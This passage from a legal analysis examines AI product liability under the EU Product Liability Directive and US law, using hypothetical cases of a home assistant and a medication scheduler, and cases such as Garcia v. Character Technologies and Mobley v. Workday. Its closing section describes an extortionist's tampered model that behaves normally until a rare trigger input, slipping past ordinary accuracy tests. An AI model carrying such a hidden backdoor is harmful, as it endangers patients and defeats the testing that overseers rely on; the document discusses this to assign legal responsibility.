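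A breach of the act can amount to a product defect, as heise online's *Software providers beware* notes, but the kind of breach matters. A court presumes a defect when the claimant proves that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred. If the integrator ships the assistant in 2028 with a known vulnerability that lets strangers control the heating, the translator has a strong case for the presumption. A report that arrives a day late is much weaker evidence of a defect, because it does not change how safe the assistant was in her home. The report may still help her by showing when the integrator knew about the problem, and therefore how long it went without supplying a fix.

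Compliance with the act will help a manufacturer argue that its product was safe enough, but a manufacturer that obeyed every security rule is still liable if its product was unsafe. Article 11 contains a defense for defects that are "due to compliance" with legal requirements, but this covers only the unusual case where the law required the feature that made the product dangerous.

European governments could not fix this by copying Ohio's safe harbor, because Article 3 generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than the directive. Article 15 also forbids national law from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to victims, and Recital 56 gives a damages cap as an example of such a limit. An American drafter who wants both strict liability and a safe harbor would have to depart from the European model on this point.

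### Include updates and missing updates

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, as when someone damages a kettle in a warehouse. Article 11 removes this defense when the defect is caused by software, a software update, a related digital service or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates itself or through someone else, or when it approves another firm's changes.

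If the integrator's June update accidentally disables frost protection, the integrator is responsible for the damage in December, even though the assistant was safe when the translator bought it. It is also responsible if its failure to supply a security update leaves the assistant open to attack. According to Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that decides not to write a patch must pay for any covered damage that results.

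The directive has no equivalent of the Solarium Commission's 90-day deadline. If the flaw made the assistant defective from the first day, the integrator can owe compensation for harm that occurs the next day. This is harsher on vendors, but they have less reason to rush out a patch, since they also pay for covered damage that a bad patch causes.

A court may reduce or refuse the translator's compensation if she carelessly fails to install a patch the integrator offered. It is harder for the vendor to argue that she was careless if the software installs its own updates.

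A vendor's liability after it ends support is less clear. Control depends on the ability to supply updates, which a vendor does not lose by announcing that it will stop. A vendor could therefore remain responsible for an old assistant it no longer wants to maintain. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to document their support periods and end-of-support decisions. These records would help show what buyers could expect, but they may not end the vendor's control.

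For AI, liability depends heavily on how the vendor supplies the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it because it can change the model at any time. If it instead lets customers download the model's weights, it may be unable to update those copies and could more easily argue that its control ended at the download. It would still be liable if the model was already defective at that point and the directive's other conditions were met.

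### Prove defect and causation when the model is opaque

Under strict liability, the translator does not have to prove that the integrator was careless, but she must still prove the defect, her damage and the causal link between them. She does not know how the model works, and the integrator holds most of the evidence. Even the integrator's engineers may be unable to explain why the model cut the heating when it did.

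She would first ask the court for a disclosure order under Article 9. She needs enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the burst pipe, the weather records and an app history showing that the heating went off. She could then request the assistant's logs, its update history and the integrator's tests at low temperatures. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by letting only a few people see them.

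Raw data would not help the claimant much, so the court can order the integrator to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. Under recital 42, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant has to compile from what it already holds. In an AI case, a timeline of temperatures, instructions and model versions may be far more useful than the model's weights.

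The directive then offers her five presumptions, each of which replaces part of the proof.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | How the translator might use it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The integrator withholds the logs |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | Defect | The assistant has no logging function, though the law required one |
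| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | Defect | The heating went off during a hard frost |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | Failed frost protection typically leads to burst pipes |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | The records do not explain the model's behavior |

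The last presumption matters most for AI. Courts in many countries normally require a high degree of probability, which a claimant who cannot inspect the model may never be able to show. Under this presumption, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. She must argue that proving her case is excessively difficult, but under recital 48 she does not have to prove that difficulty, explain the AI system's characteristics, or show how they make her case harder to prove.

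The integrator can rebut any of these presumptions. It might use its logs to show that the translator switched the heating off herself, or that a power cut stopped the boiler an hour before the assistant acted. Good records therefore help a careful vendor as well as the claimant. The presumptions help claimants least when the harm has many possible causes. If a chatbot user develops depression, for example, the illness alone does not make it likely that the chatbot caused it.

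American claimants have stronger tools for obtaining evidence than European claimants but weaker presumptions. In a federal lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents and question the other's employees under oath before trial, without a judge's approval for each request. The demands must be proportionate, and courts can punish a party that withholds evidence. Under the Restatement's rule on product liability, an American jury may also infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. But the jury may refuse to draw that inference, whereas a European court must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction unless the manufacturer rebuts it. Under European rules, a claim like the one over the South Carolina baby monitor might have succeeded with less technical proof.

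### Test the remaining defenses

The translator can sue the integrator as the assistant's manufacturer, and can also sue the model provider if its model was a defective component. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can instead sue its importer or authorised representative, or in some cases the company that stored and shipped the product. A shop that sold the product becomes liable if she asks it to name a responsible firm in the EU or its own supplier, and the shop doesn't answer within a month.

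A manufacturer also has a defense if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which will matter when an unreleased model harms someone during testing. Software vendors are most likely to fight over the development-risk defense, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

This is a high bar because Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced objective knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer knew, and cost is not part of the test. The payroll vendor was not negligent when it skipped a search that would have cost more than it saved. But if the hidden flaw had caused damage covered by the directive, the vendor could not easily claim it was undiscoverable, because specialists using existing methods would probably have found it.

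If the manufacturer still controls the software, the relevant period continues after the sale. A flaw that no one could find in January may become discoverable in June because a better AI tool appears or a researcher publishes a new attack. A vendor that can still send updates then loses the defense for later harm. As AI makes flaws easier to find, the defense will cover fewer of them.

With AI, much depends on how the parties describe the defect. The integrator will say that the model learned an obscure pattern from one customer's habits, which nobody could have predicted. The translator will say that the heating controller had no minimum temperature, which any engineer could have noticed. Her description is more convincing here, because letting a learning system switch off the heating was obviously dangerous, even if the exact sequence of events was not obvious. A manufacturer would have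 a better argument if a model failed in a way that no known test could reveal and no ordinary safeguard could contain.

The result may also depend on the country. According to Reed Smith, Germany keeps the defense, except for genetically engineered products, while Finland plans to continue excluding it altogether. A vendor could therefore owe full damages in Finland for an undiscoverable flaw but nothing in Germany.

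A claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period, but a routine update does not.

### Check which national law is in force

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with draft legislation and seven still taking initial steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

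Germany has since finished as well. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry closed its consultation on a draft on 12 November, but Januschewsky reported that, as of 4 December, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

A government's delay in implementing the directive is a problem for victims because, under general EU law, a person usually cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed, and a victim who still lost out might have a claim against the state. Vendors have little reason to rely on the delay, since they will often sell the same software in countries that have implemented the directive.

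The new national laws will also differ in some ways. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, Danish courts could order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents, while Finland would limit orders to how a party presents existing evidence and would not enforce them with fines. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easier wording for the presumption based on excessive difficulty. The directive does not clearly permit that change, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

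In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the Product Liability Directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under national rules on fault. Those rules can cover losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination and, in some countries, purely financial loss. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so.

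Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about reviving the withdrawn rules. A Green member argued for liability by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The Product Liability Directive already covers the exploding charger, and it would cover an AI system that did the same damage. An AI agent that empties a bank account is a stronger argument for a new law, because the victim must still rely on contract, payment law or national rules on fault, without the directive's help in proving what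 the AI did.

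## Divide responsibility among model provider, integrator and deployer

The German translator bought her home assistant herself, but many AI systems reach people through a deployer, a business separate from the firms that made the system. When such a system harms someone, the law has to set how much the model provider, the integrator and the deployer each pay.

Suppose an American home-care company uses a medication assistant that reads patients' prescriptions and schedules the doses that care workers give. An integrator built the assistant on a provider's model. For a month the assistant leaves doses out of its schedules, and it also deletes some care records. The missed doses cause $1.0 million in injuries. The company spends $0.3 million reconstructing the deleted records and loses $1.7 million in business as clients leave. No attacker is involved, and the figures are invented.

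### Trace the fault through the chain

A court or a drafter can ask where the fault arose, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, who controlled the system at the time, who knew about the risk, and who dealt with the victim.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and running the same tests on it and on the modified version to find where the fault arose. Suppose investigators run 2,000 old prescription lists through the original model and the finished assistant, and the assistant drops a dose from 60 of them. If the original model drops a dose from only 2, the integrator almost certainly introduced the fault. If it drops a dose from 58, the fault was there before the integrator changed the model. If it drops a dose from 25, the model provider and the integrator probably both contributed.

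The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anyone sues. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary archive of original models. If a provider had deposited no copy, a new law could require courts to presume that the fault was in its model until the provider showed otherwise.

An integrator that knows a model's error rate and uses it to read medication lists without any check is at fault, even if the original model makes the same errors. One proposal would generally hold the provider liable if the original model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. That test is too broad for a general-purpose model, which may misread a few medication lists in 2,000 and still be good at summarizing meetings.

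The firm where the fault arose may also not be the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose the model tends to drop the last line of long lists. The provider could retrain it for $2 million. The integrator could spend $20,000 on a check that compares the number of medicines on the list with the number in the schedule. The home-care company could have a nurse check every schedule for $150,000 a year. If we consider only this chain, the integrator should have acted. But if 500 integrators need the same check, they will spend $10 million in total, so retraining the model is cheaper, which a court can easily miss when it sees one accident at a time.

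A provider that runs the model on its own servers can change it after the sale. If it did so the night before the first missed dose, neither the integrator nor the home-care company could have tested the new version. According to *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software industry lobby group BSA, model developers typically know how they built a model but seldom how others use it, while integrators know what they changed and deployers know how the system performs in their own work.

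Teichmann (2026) similarly argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that duties should follow control, along with foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under the AI Act, model providers must give integrators information about their models, while deployers of high-risk systems must arrange human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's regulatory duties do not settle who pays damages, but a log showing which version of the model wrote which schedule would help a court decide.

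Responsibility can also depend on what each party knew. A provider that knows its model drops lines and tells nobody deserves more blame than one that learns of the problem when everyone else does. If the provider warns the integrator and the integrator sells the assistant anyway, most of the blame shifts to the integrator. A warning should count only if it reaches someone who can act on it, so a sentence deep in the model's technical documentation would not count as a warning to a care worker giving out pills.

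The patient probably knows only the home-care company, which sent someone to the house and took on the job of giving the medicine. That direct contact is a good reason to let the patient collect from that company and leave the three businesses to divide the cost among themselves, though it doesn't prove the company was at fault.

### Choose a rule for splitting the damages

Suppose a jury finds the provider 70 percent responsible for the injuries, the integrator 20 percent and the home-care company 10 percent.

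If the law divides liability by fault, each firm pays only its own share of the $1.0 million. The provider pays $700,000, the integrator $200,000 and the deployer $100,000. The patients have to sue all three firms to recover in full, and if the provider is bankrupt, they lose $700,000.

Under joint liability with recourse, the patients can collect the full $1.0 million from any of the liable firms. Recourse is the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover some or all of the money from others responsible. If the provider is bankrupt, the integrator might pay everything, recover $100,000 from the home-care company, and bear the remaining $900,000 despite having only a fifth of the fault. This is hard on the integrator, but it fully compensates the patients, who were not at fault.

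Some American states have abolished joint liability for most negligence claims, while others have kept it. California generally keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering.

A law can also channel liability to one party, which then pays regardless of what the others did. International treaties on nuclear accidents channel liability to the plant's operator. The victim knows whom to sue, and only one firm needs to insure against the claims. The Solarium Commission's bill comes close to channelling for software because the only defendant is the "final goods assembler". For the medication assistant, that would be the integrator.

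The integrator is the natural choice, since it selects the model, designs the safeguards and usually has contracts with both of the other firms. But BSA notes in a separate article that many integrators are small or medium-sized, and a small firm may be unable to pay for serious injuries. If it also has no recourse against a large provider that supplied a bad model, the provider has little reason to improve it.

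A drafter can apply different rules to different losses. Joint liability suits patients' injuries, because patients did not choose the firms and cannot check their finances. Dividing liability by fault suits the home-care company's own losses, because the company chose its supplier and could have asked about the supplier's insurance.

### Decide when a component supplier is liable

An American court has to decide whether the model provider is liable at all before it divides the damages. The component-parts doctrine protects a firm that supplies a sound component to someone who designs a bad product around it. A company that makes ordinary electric switches, for example, is not liable for every dangerous machine that contains one.

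Under the Restatement's test, which Florida courts follow, the supplier loses this protection in two cases. The supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A general-purpose model with a known, ordinary error rate may well be sound, and its provider would owe nothing if an integrator chose to use it on prescriptions. But if the provider's engineers help the integrator adapt the model for medicines, they may be participating in the design. This discourages providers from helping customers build safe products, because helping carries more legal risk than selling access without asking how the model will be used.

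In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the doctrine to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. The founders of Character Technologies had earlier developed language models at Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume the facts alleged in Garcia's complaint were true.

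The judge held that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies merely used technology similar to a model Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the underlying model had been invented and first built at Google. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialized chips. The judge found that such considerable involvement could amount to substantial participation. She contrasted it with an earlier case in which a maker of car seats had not substantially participated in building a car merely by designing its seats with the carmaker.

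The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which Garcia said led her son to read too much into its words. Google's cloud computing was therefore a weak basis for the component claim, because chips may be essential to a chatbot but do not make it sound human. The claim that Google had helped create the model was much stronger.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let that claim proceed as well. Google's own employees had studied the dangers of its models, and Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter, which offered everyone the same services. This reasoning would matter to a model provider that keeps tailoring its services to a customer after learning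 that the customer's product is dangerous.

Character Technologies argued that software is not subject to strict product liability, but the court rejected its motion, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Google told Law360 that it had made neither the app nor any of its components.

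No jury decided Garcia's case. In January 2026 the companies agreed "in principle" to settle several such lawsuits, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The ruling shows that a component claim against a model provider can survive an early challenge, but it does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle.

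### Ask whether the vendor shared in its customer's decision

*Mobley v. Workday* tests another way to hold an integrator liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in Mobley v. Workday but let Mobley pursue claims that Workday's software had discriminatory effects. She reasoned that Workday could be an agent because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

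One objection is that an agent normally works under someone else's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's software scores people. Chang (2026) answers in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, overrule a result or cancel the contract. Chang would treat a vendor that scores or ranks applicants as taking part in the hiring decision, and a vendor that only stores applications as the supplier of a tool.

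Under that test, the medication assistant takes part in the company's decisions because a dose it leaves out may never reach the patient. But the phrase "any agent" comes from discrimination statutes, so the theory does not automatically apply to injuries.

Making the vendor liable does not release the employer. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites lawyers and the federal employment agency as saying that employers must check outside tools for bias. The agency withdrew its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, but Chang points out that the statute has not changed.

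The case is far from a verdict. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over forty to join a nationwide age-discrimination claim. Sellers reported that in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. According to HR Dive, Workday has argued, citing two appeals courts, that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over discriminatory effects.

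On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company describes itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the disputed features and that each customer decides how to configure them. The hearing on breaking up the age claim is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

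The argument about configuration eventually worked for another vendor, CoreLogic, which sold tenant-screening software. In 2019, a federal court in Connecticut held that fair-housing law applied to CoreLogic even though its customers set the criteria. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites this ruling as evidence that vendors' traditional protection is eroding. After a 2023 trial, however, the same court rejected the fair-housing claims against CoreLogic because the landlord had chosen the criteria and made the decision. Workday's software is more likely to count as a participant if the evidence shows that it ranked people by criteria that employers did not set.

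A vendor's work for a customer can also create a duty to that customer's own customers. After hackers stole data about Marriott hotel guests, guests sued both Marriott and Accenture, which ran some of Marriott's IT. In October 2020, a federal judge in Maryland allowed negligence claims against Accenture to proceed. According to the IAPP, he found that Accenture owed the guests an independent duty of care, largely because it had spent years setting up and maintaining the security systems that the hackers compromised.

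The Accenture ruling came early in the case, and no court appears to have decided whether the company was careless. An appeals court has twice overturned orders that let guests sue as a class, most recently in June 2025, because of a waiver in Marriott's loyalty program terms. Still, the ruling's reasoning would apply better to an integrator that monitors the medication assistant every day than to one that has no further role after delivering it.

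### Apply the European rules on components and fine-tuning

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a victim can recover full compensation from either the manufacturer of the finished product or the maker of the component that made it defective. A patient with a covered injury can therefore sue the integrator without first working out whether the defect came from the model or the integration.

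Under Article 11, the component maker has a defense if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The IAPP notes that American vendors may have a similar "contract specification" defense. The provider has a good defense if the integrator told it to shorten every answer to 200 words and this cut off the last medicine. It also has one if its model was sound and the integrator chose the wrong model for the job.

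National law governs how a firm that has paid the victim recovers money from the others. Under the directive, however, an integrator cannot recover from the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the integrator waived that right in their contract. This protects a start-up from an integrator's claim that could bankrupt it, while the victim can still sue both firms.

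A deployer may also be a manufacturer. If the home-care company puts its own brand on the assistant and presents itself as the maker, Article 4 treats it as one. The definition also includes a company that develops a product for its own use.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, may count as a substantial modification. Under Article 8, a firm that substantially modifies a product becomes a manufacturer only if it acts outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the product or puts it into service. The new manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part it did not affect.

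Hacker and Holweg classify the main ways of adapting a model.

| Change | Does it make the firm a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Writing new standing instructions for the model | Usually no |
| Letting the model look things up in general documents | No |
| Letting it look things up in sensitive material, such as nuclear safety data | Yes, if tests reveal a major risk |
| Light fine-tuning on limited data | Usually no |
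| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Yes |
| Training on human or AI feedback about its answers | Yes |
| Removing safeguards by altering the model's weights | Yes |
| Training a smaller model to imitate the original | Yes, because it is a new model |

Their test starts from a threshold that the EU's AI Office suggested for the AI Act, under which a change is significant if it uses at least a third of the computing power that went into the original model. They add that a smaller change is also substantial if it makes the model much riskier. In *Unpacking the AI Stack*, BSA objects to numerical thresholds, arguing that computing power does not track risk. It asks for a high, qualitative threshold so that routine fine-tuning does not give an integrator a model developer's duties.

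BSA is right that computing power is a poor measure for liability. A few hours of fine-tuning could make the medication model give confident answers when it should request help, while a much longer run might only improve its Spanish. The directive's fallback test is based on hazards rather than computing power. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply instead, so that a firm would have the same status under both laws, but no court has decided this.

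The dispute over fine-tuning has limited importance for most integrators. The integrator developed the medication assistant, so it is already the assistant's manufacturer, even if it never changed the model. BSA also wants the AI Act to exempt integrators from a model provider's duties when they build a modified model into their own applications, but this would not change their position under the directive.

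Substantial modification matters more to a firm that changes someone else's finished product. The home-care company could itself become a manufacturer if it retrained the assistant on its own records without the integrator's involvement. Fine-tuning can also help the original provider, because evidence that the original model worked properly suggests a later change caused the defect.

How the integrator fine-tunes the model may also matter. A provider that sells fine-tuning on its own servers arguably authorises the changes its customers make there. If so, those changes are within its control, and it cannot escape liability merely because the defect arose later. The provider could reply that it offered a tool and never approved the particular change. A recital partly supports this reply, since merely making it technically possible to connect another product is not consent.

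### Compare the American proposals

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product-liability claim for harm from AI systems. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it has not become law. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could cover losses that the EU directive and the American economic loss rule exclude.

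The bill would suit the medication assistant case well if the fault was in the model or the integration, since the integrator would probably count as a developer too. It is less suited to a deployer that was merely careless, such as a home-care company that forgot to act on a warning. That company has not intentionally misused anything, so patients would probably have to sue it under state negligence law.

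California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This stops all three firms from blaming the assistant, but it does not divide the damages among them. Each can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was less at fault than the others. Similarly, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defense to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, Mills reports.

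BSA wants each company's duties to fit its role, because a firm cannot fix problems it cannot see or control. It also wants integrators to tell the next company in the chain what they changed. This is sensible for regulation, and better information would make faults easier to trace. But BSA's papers are about duties to prevent harm and do not settle who should compensate a patient. If a lawmaker applied the same principle to damages, liability would probably be split by fault, and the patient would have to find out which firm knew what. A law could give each firm different duties and still make all of them jointly liable for injuries.

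### Work out the bill for the medication assistant

The home-care company's total loss and the patients' injuries come to $3.0 million. Who bears it depends on where the fault lay, and three versions of the story lead to different fault shares:

- **Model:** The model drops the last line of long lists, although the provider advertised it for reading medical documents. The integrator's tests should have caught this, and the company's nurses should have noticed sooner. The shares are 70 percent for the provider, 20 percent for the integrator and 10 percent for the company.
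- **Integration:** The model works properly, but the integrator's code cuts off long lists before the model receives them. The integrator's share is 90 percent and the company's is 10 percent.
- **Ignored warning:** The integrator discovers its error before anyone is hurt and tells the company to check every schedule by hand until a fix arrives. The company's manager does nothing. The integrator's share is 20 percent and the company's is 80 percent.

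The table shows who bears the $3.0 million before any contract terms apply. The United States figures assume a state that divides liability by share of fault. The hypothetical negligence statute lets the company recover financial losses from every careless vendor in the chain, and the figures assume that no vendor qualifies for the statute's safe harbor. The European figures, also in dollars, assume that the same events happen in Europe and that the patients sue only the integrator.

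| Main fault | Law | Provider | Integrator | Home-care company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Present US law | $0.7m | $0.2m | $2.1m |
| Model | Negligence statute | $2.1m | $0.6m | $0.3m |
| Model | EU law, before recourse | $0 | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Integration | Present US law | $0 | $0.9m | $2.1m |
| Integration | Negligence statute | $0 | $2.7m | $0.3m |
| Integration | EU law, before recourse | $0 | $1.0m | $2.0m |
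| Ignored warning | Present US law | $0 | $0.2m | $2.8m |
| Ignored warning | Negligence statute | $0 | $0.6m | $2.4m |
| Ignored warning | EU law, before recourse | $0 | $1.0m | $2.0m |

Under present US law, the firms share liability only for the $1.0 million in injuries. Under the economic loss rule, the company usually bears its own $1.7 million in lost business and probably the $0.3 million in lost data. Courts disagree about whether destroyed data counts as damaged property. If a court decided that it does, and the fault was in the model, the provider would owe another $210,000 and the integrator another $60,000.

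The negligence statute applies the same fault shares to the whole $3.0 million. If the fault was in the integration, the company bears $0.3 million instead of $2.1 million. But if the statute followed Musser's near-privity rule, the company probably could not sue the provider for financial loss. If the fault was in the model, the company would then bear $1.4 million that it could not recover from anyone else, unless the law made the integrator liable to its customer for the component it chose.

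If the safe harbor blocks claims for financial loss but not for injuries, and both vendors qualify, the result is the same as under present US law. A full immunity could therefore undo the reform in the cases it was meant for. Under a rebuttable presumption, the company could still recover by proving that the integrator had skipped a cheap and widely available safeguard, such as the $20,000 check on the number of medicines.

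In Europe, the directive covers the patients' injuries but none of the company's $2.0 million, because it is a business. The company might still have a claim under its contract or national law.

The patients have the same claim against the integrator whether the fault lies in the model, the integration or the ignored warning. In the last case the assistant is still defective, and Article 13 does not let the integrator pay the patients less because the company was also careless. The patients could also sue the company under national law.

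Fault also affects how much the integrator can recover from the other firms. If national law divides the damages by the same shares, the integrator could recover $0.7 million from the provider when the model was at fault. When the company ignored the warning, the integrator could recover $0.8 million from it, provided national law also allows such a claim against a deployer. Every firm would then bear the same amount as under current US law. But if the provider went bankrupt, the integrator would lose the $0.7 million in Europe, whereas the patients would lose it in a US state that divides liability by fault.

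The drafter of a negligence statute also has to decide whether the company that ignored the warning can recover any of its own losses. Many American states deny all recovery to a claimant who was mostly to blame. Under that rule, the company would recover nothing, and the integrator would pay $0.2 million instead of $0.6 million. Reducing the company's award in proportion to its fault is better, because the company still has a strong reason to act on warnings and the integrator still pays for part of the harm its code caused.

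## Handle an attack that came through the AI component

Now suppose an extortionist makes the medication assistant leave out doses and demands money from the home-care company to stop. The patients suffer the same $1.0 million in injuries, but the component is now compromised rather than faulty. All three firms can argue that a criminal caused the injuries.

The extortionist is the most to blame. But the police may never find the extortionist, who probably could not pay $1.0 million anyway. In practice, the law has to place the loss on either the patients or the firms that could have prevented the attack.

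### When American law makes one party pay for another's crime

When American courts make one party pay for another's crime, they usually do so because that party had a special relationship with the victim. In *Kline*, where the landlord had stopped employing a doorman, the court reasoned that only the landlord could secure the common areas and that tenants had put themselves under its control. Musser points out that software customers are often in a similar position, because they entrust their data to a vendor whose code they cannot repair. But the landlord's duty depended on its knowledge that assaults were already happening in the building.

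Other courts adjust the duty to the risk. In *Posecai v. Wal-Mart Stores*, Louisiana's highest court said in 1999 that a business must post security guards only if crime is highly foreseeable, though a lower risk may still require cheaper measures. By the same reasoning, a software vendor that knows criminals are attacking products like its own should do more to prevent attacks than a vendor without that knowledge.

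Product liability is a harder route for victims. Manufacturers must design for foreseeable misuse, but courts hesitate to extend this duty to malicious use. In the cases Musser collects, the hollow-point bullets had worked as intended, and the terrorists had substantially altered the fertilizer. In the Tylenol case, the judge wrote that making the manufacturer pay for a poisoner's tampering would be "an unprecedented extension of the common law". One exception came in 2022, when Georgia's highest court allowed a claim that Snapchat's "Speed Filter" encouraged dangerous driving.

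Vendors will compare an altered model to the poisoned Tylenol, but the comparison is weak where the vendor could still check the component. Unlike a drug company, which cannot inspect a bottle on a shop shelf, a software vendor can examine a model before releasing its product and can often replace it afterward.

The firms may also argue that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning an intervening act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. This argument usually fails when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, an integrator that failed to check a model for tampering would struggle to argue that the tampering relieves it of liability, because that risk was the main reason to check.

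Musser concludes that liability under a law aimed at hacking should depend on which attacks the vendor could foresee and how it responded. He thinks this test is incompatible with a safe harbor that certifies vendors in advance. He is right that certifiers cannot anticipate every attack, but some checks cost vendors so little that a fixed rule could sensibly require them of all vendors.

### Decide whether the criminal gets a share of the fault

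Suppose a jury finds the extortionist 70 percent responsible for the injuries, the integrator 20 percent and the home-care company 10 percent. If each party pays only its own share, the patients collect $300,000 from the two firms and have to find the extortionist to get the other $700,000.

American states disagree about whether a jury may divide fault this way. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter*, a 1991 California case about an assault at a bar, the jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the victim, so the bar owed only 20 percent of the damages for pain and suffering. Other states refuse to compare carelessness with deliberate harm. If the court left the extortionist out and kept the firms' shares in the same proportion, the integrator would pay about $667,000 and the company about $333,000.

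The Restatement takes a third approach, under which a firm that failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. The patients could then collect up to $900,000 from the integrator, covering its own 20 percent and the extortionist's 70 percent.

A drafter should settle this question in the statute. Otherwise, a careless vendor may have to pay less when the crime is worse, even if its duty existed only to prevent that crime. The Restatement's rule is the best of the three for injuries, since the patients had no way to protect themselves.

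European law leads to a similar result more directly. If the patients prove that the assistant was defective, Article 13 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive would make the integrator owe them the full $1.0 million, even though the extortionist contributed to the harm. The integrator could try to recover money from the extortionist under national law. A successful attack is not enough by itself to prove that the assistant was defective.

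### An altered model or dataset

The extortionist may have tampered with the model before the integrator received it. An altered model can behave normally until it processes a particular kind of input, so ordinary accuracy tests may miss the change. For example, if the model drops a dose only when a prescription contains a combination that appears once in 100,000 prescriptions, a test on 2,000 random prescriptions would have about a 2 percent chance of including at least one.

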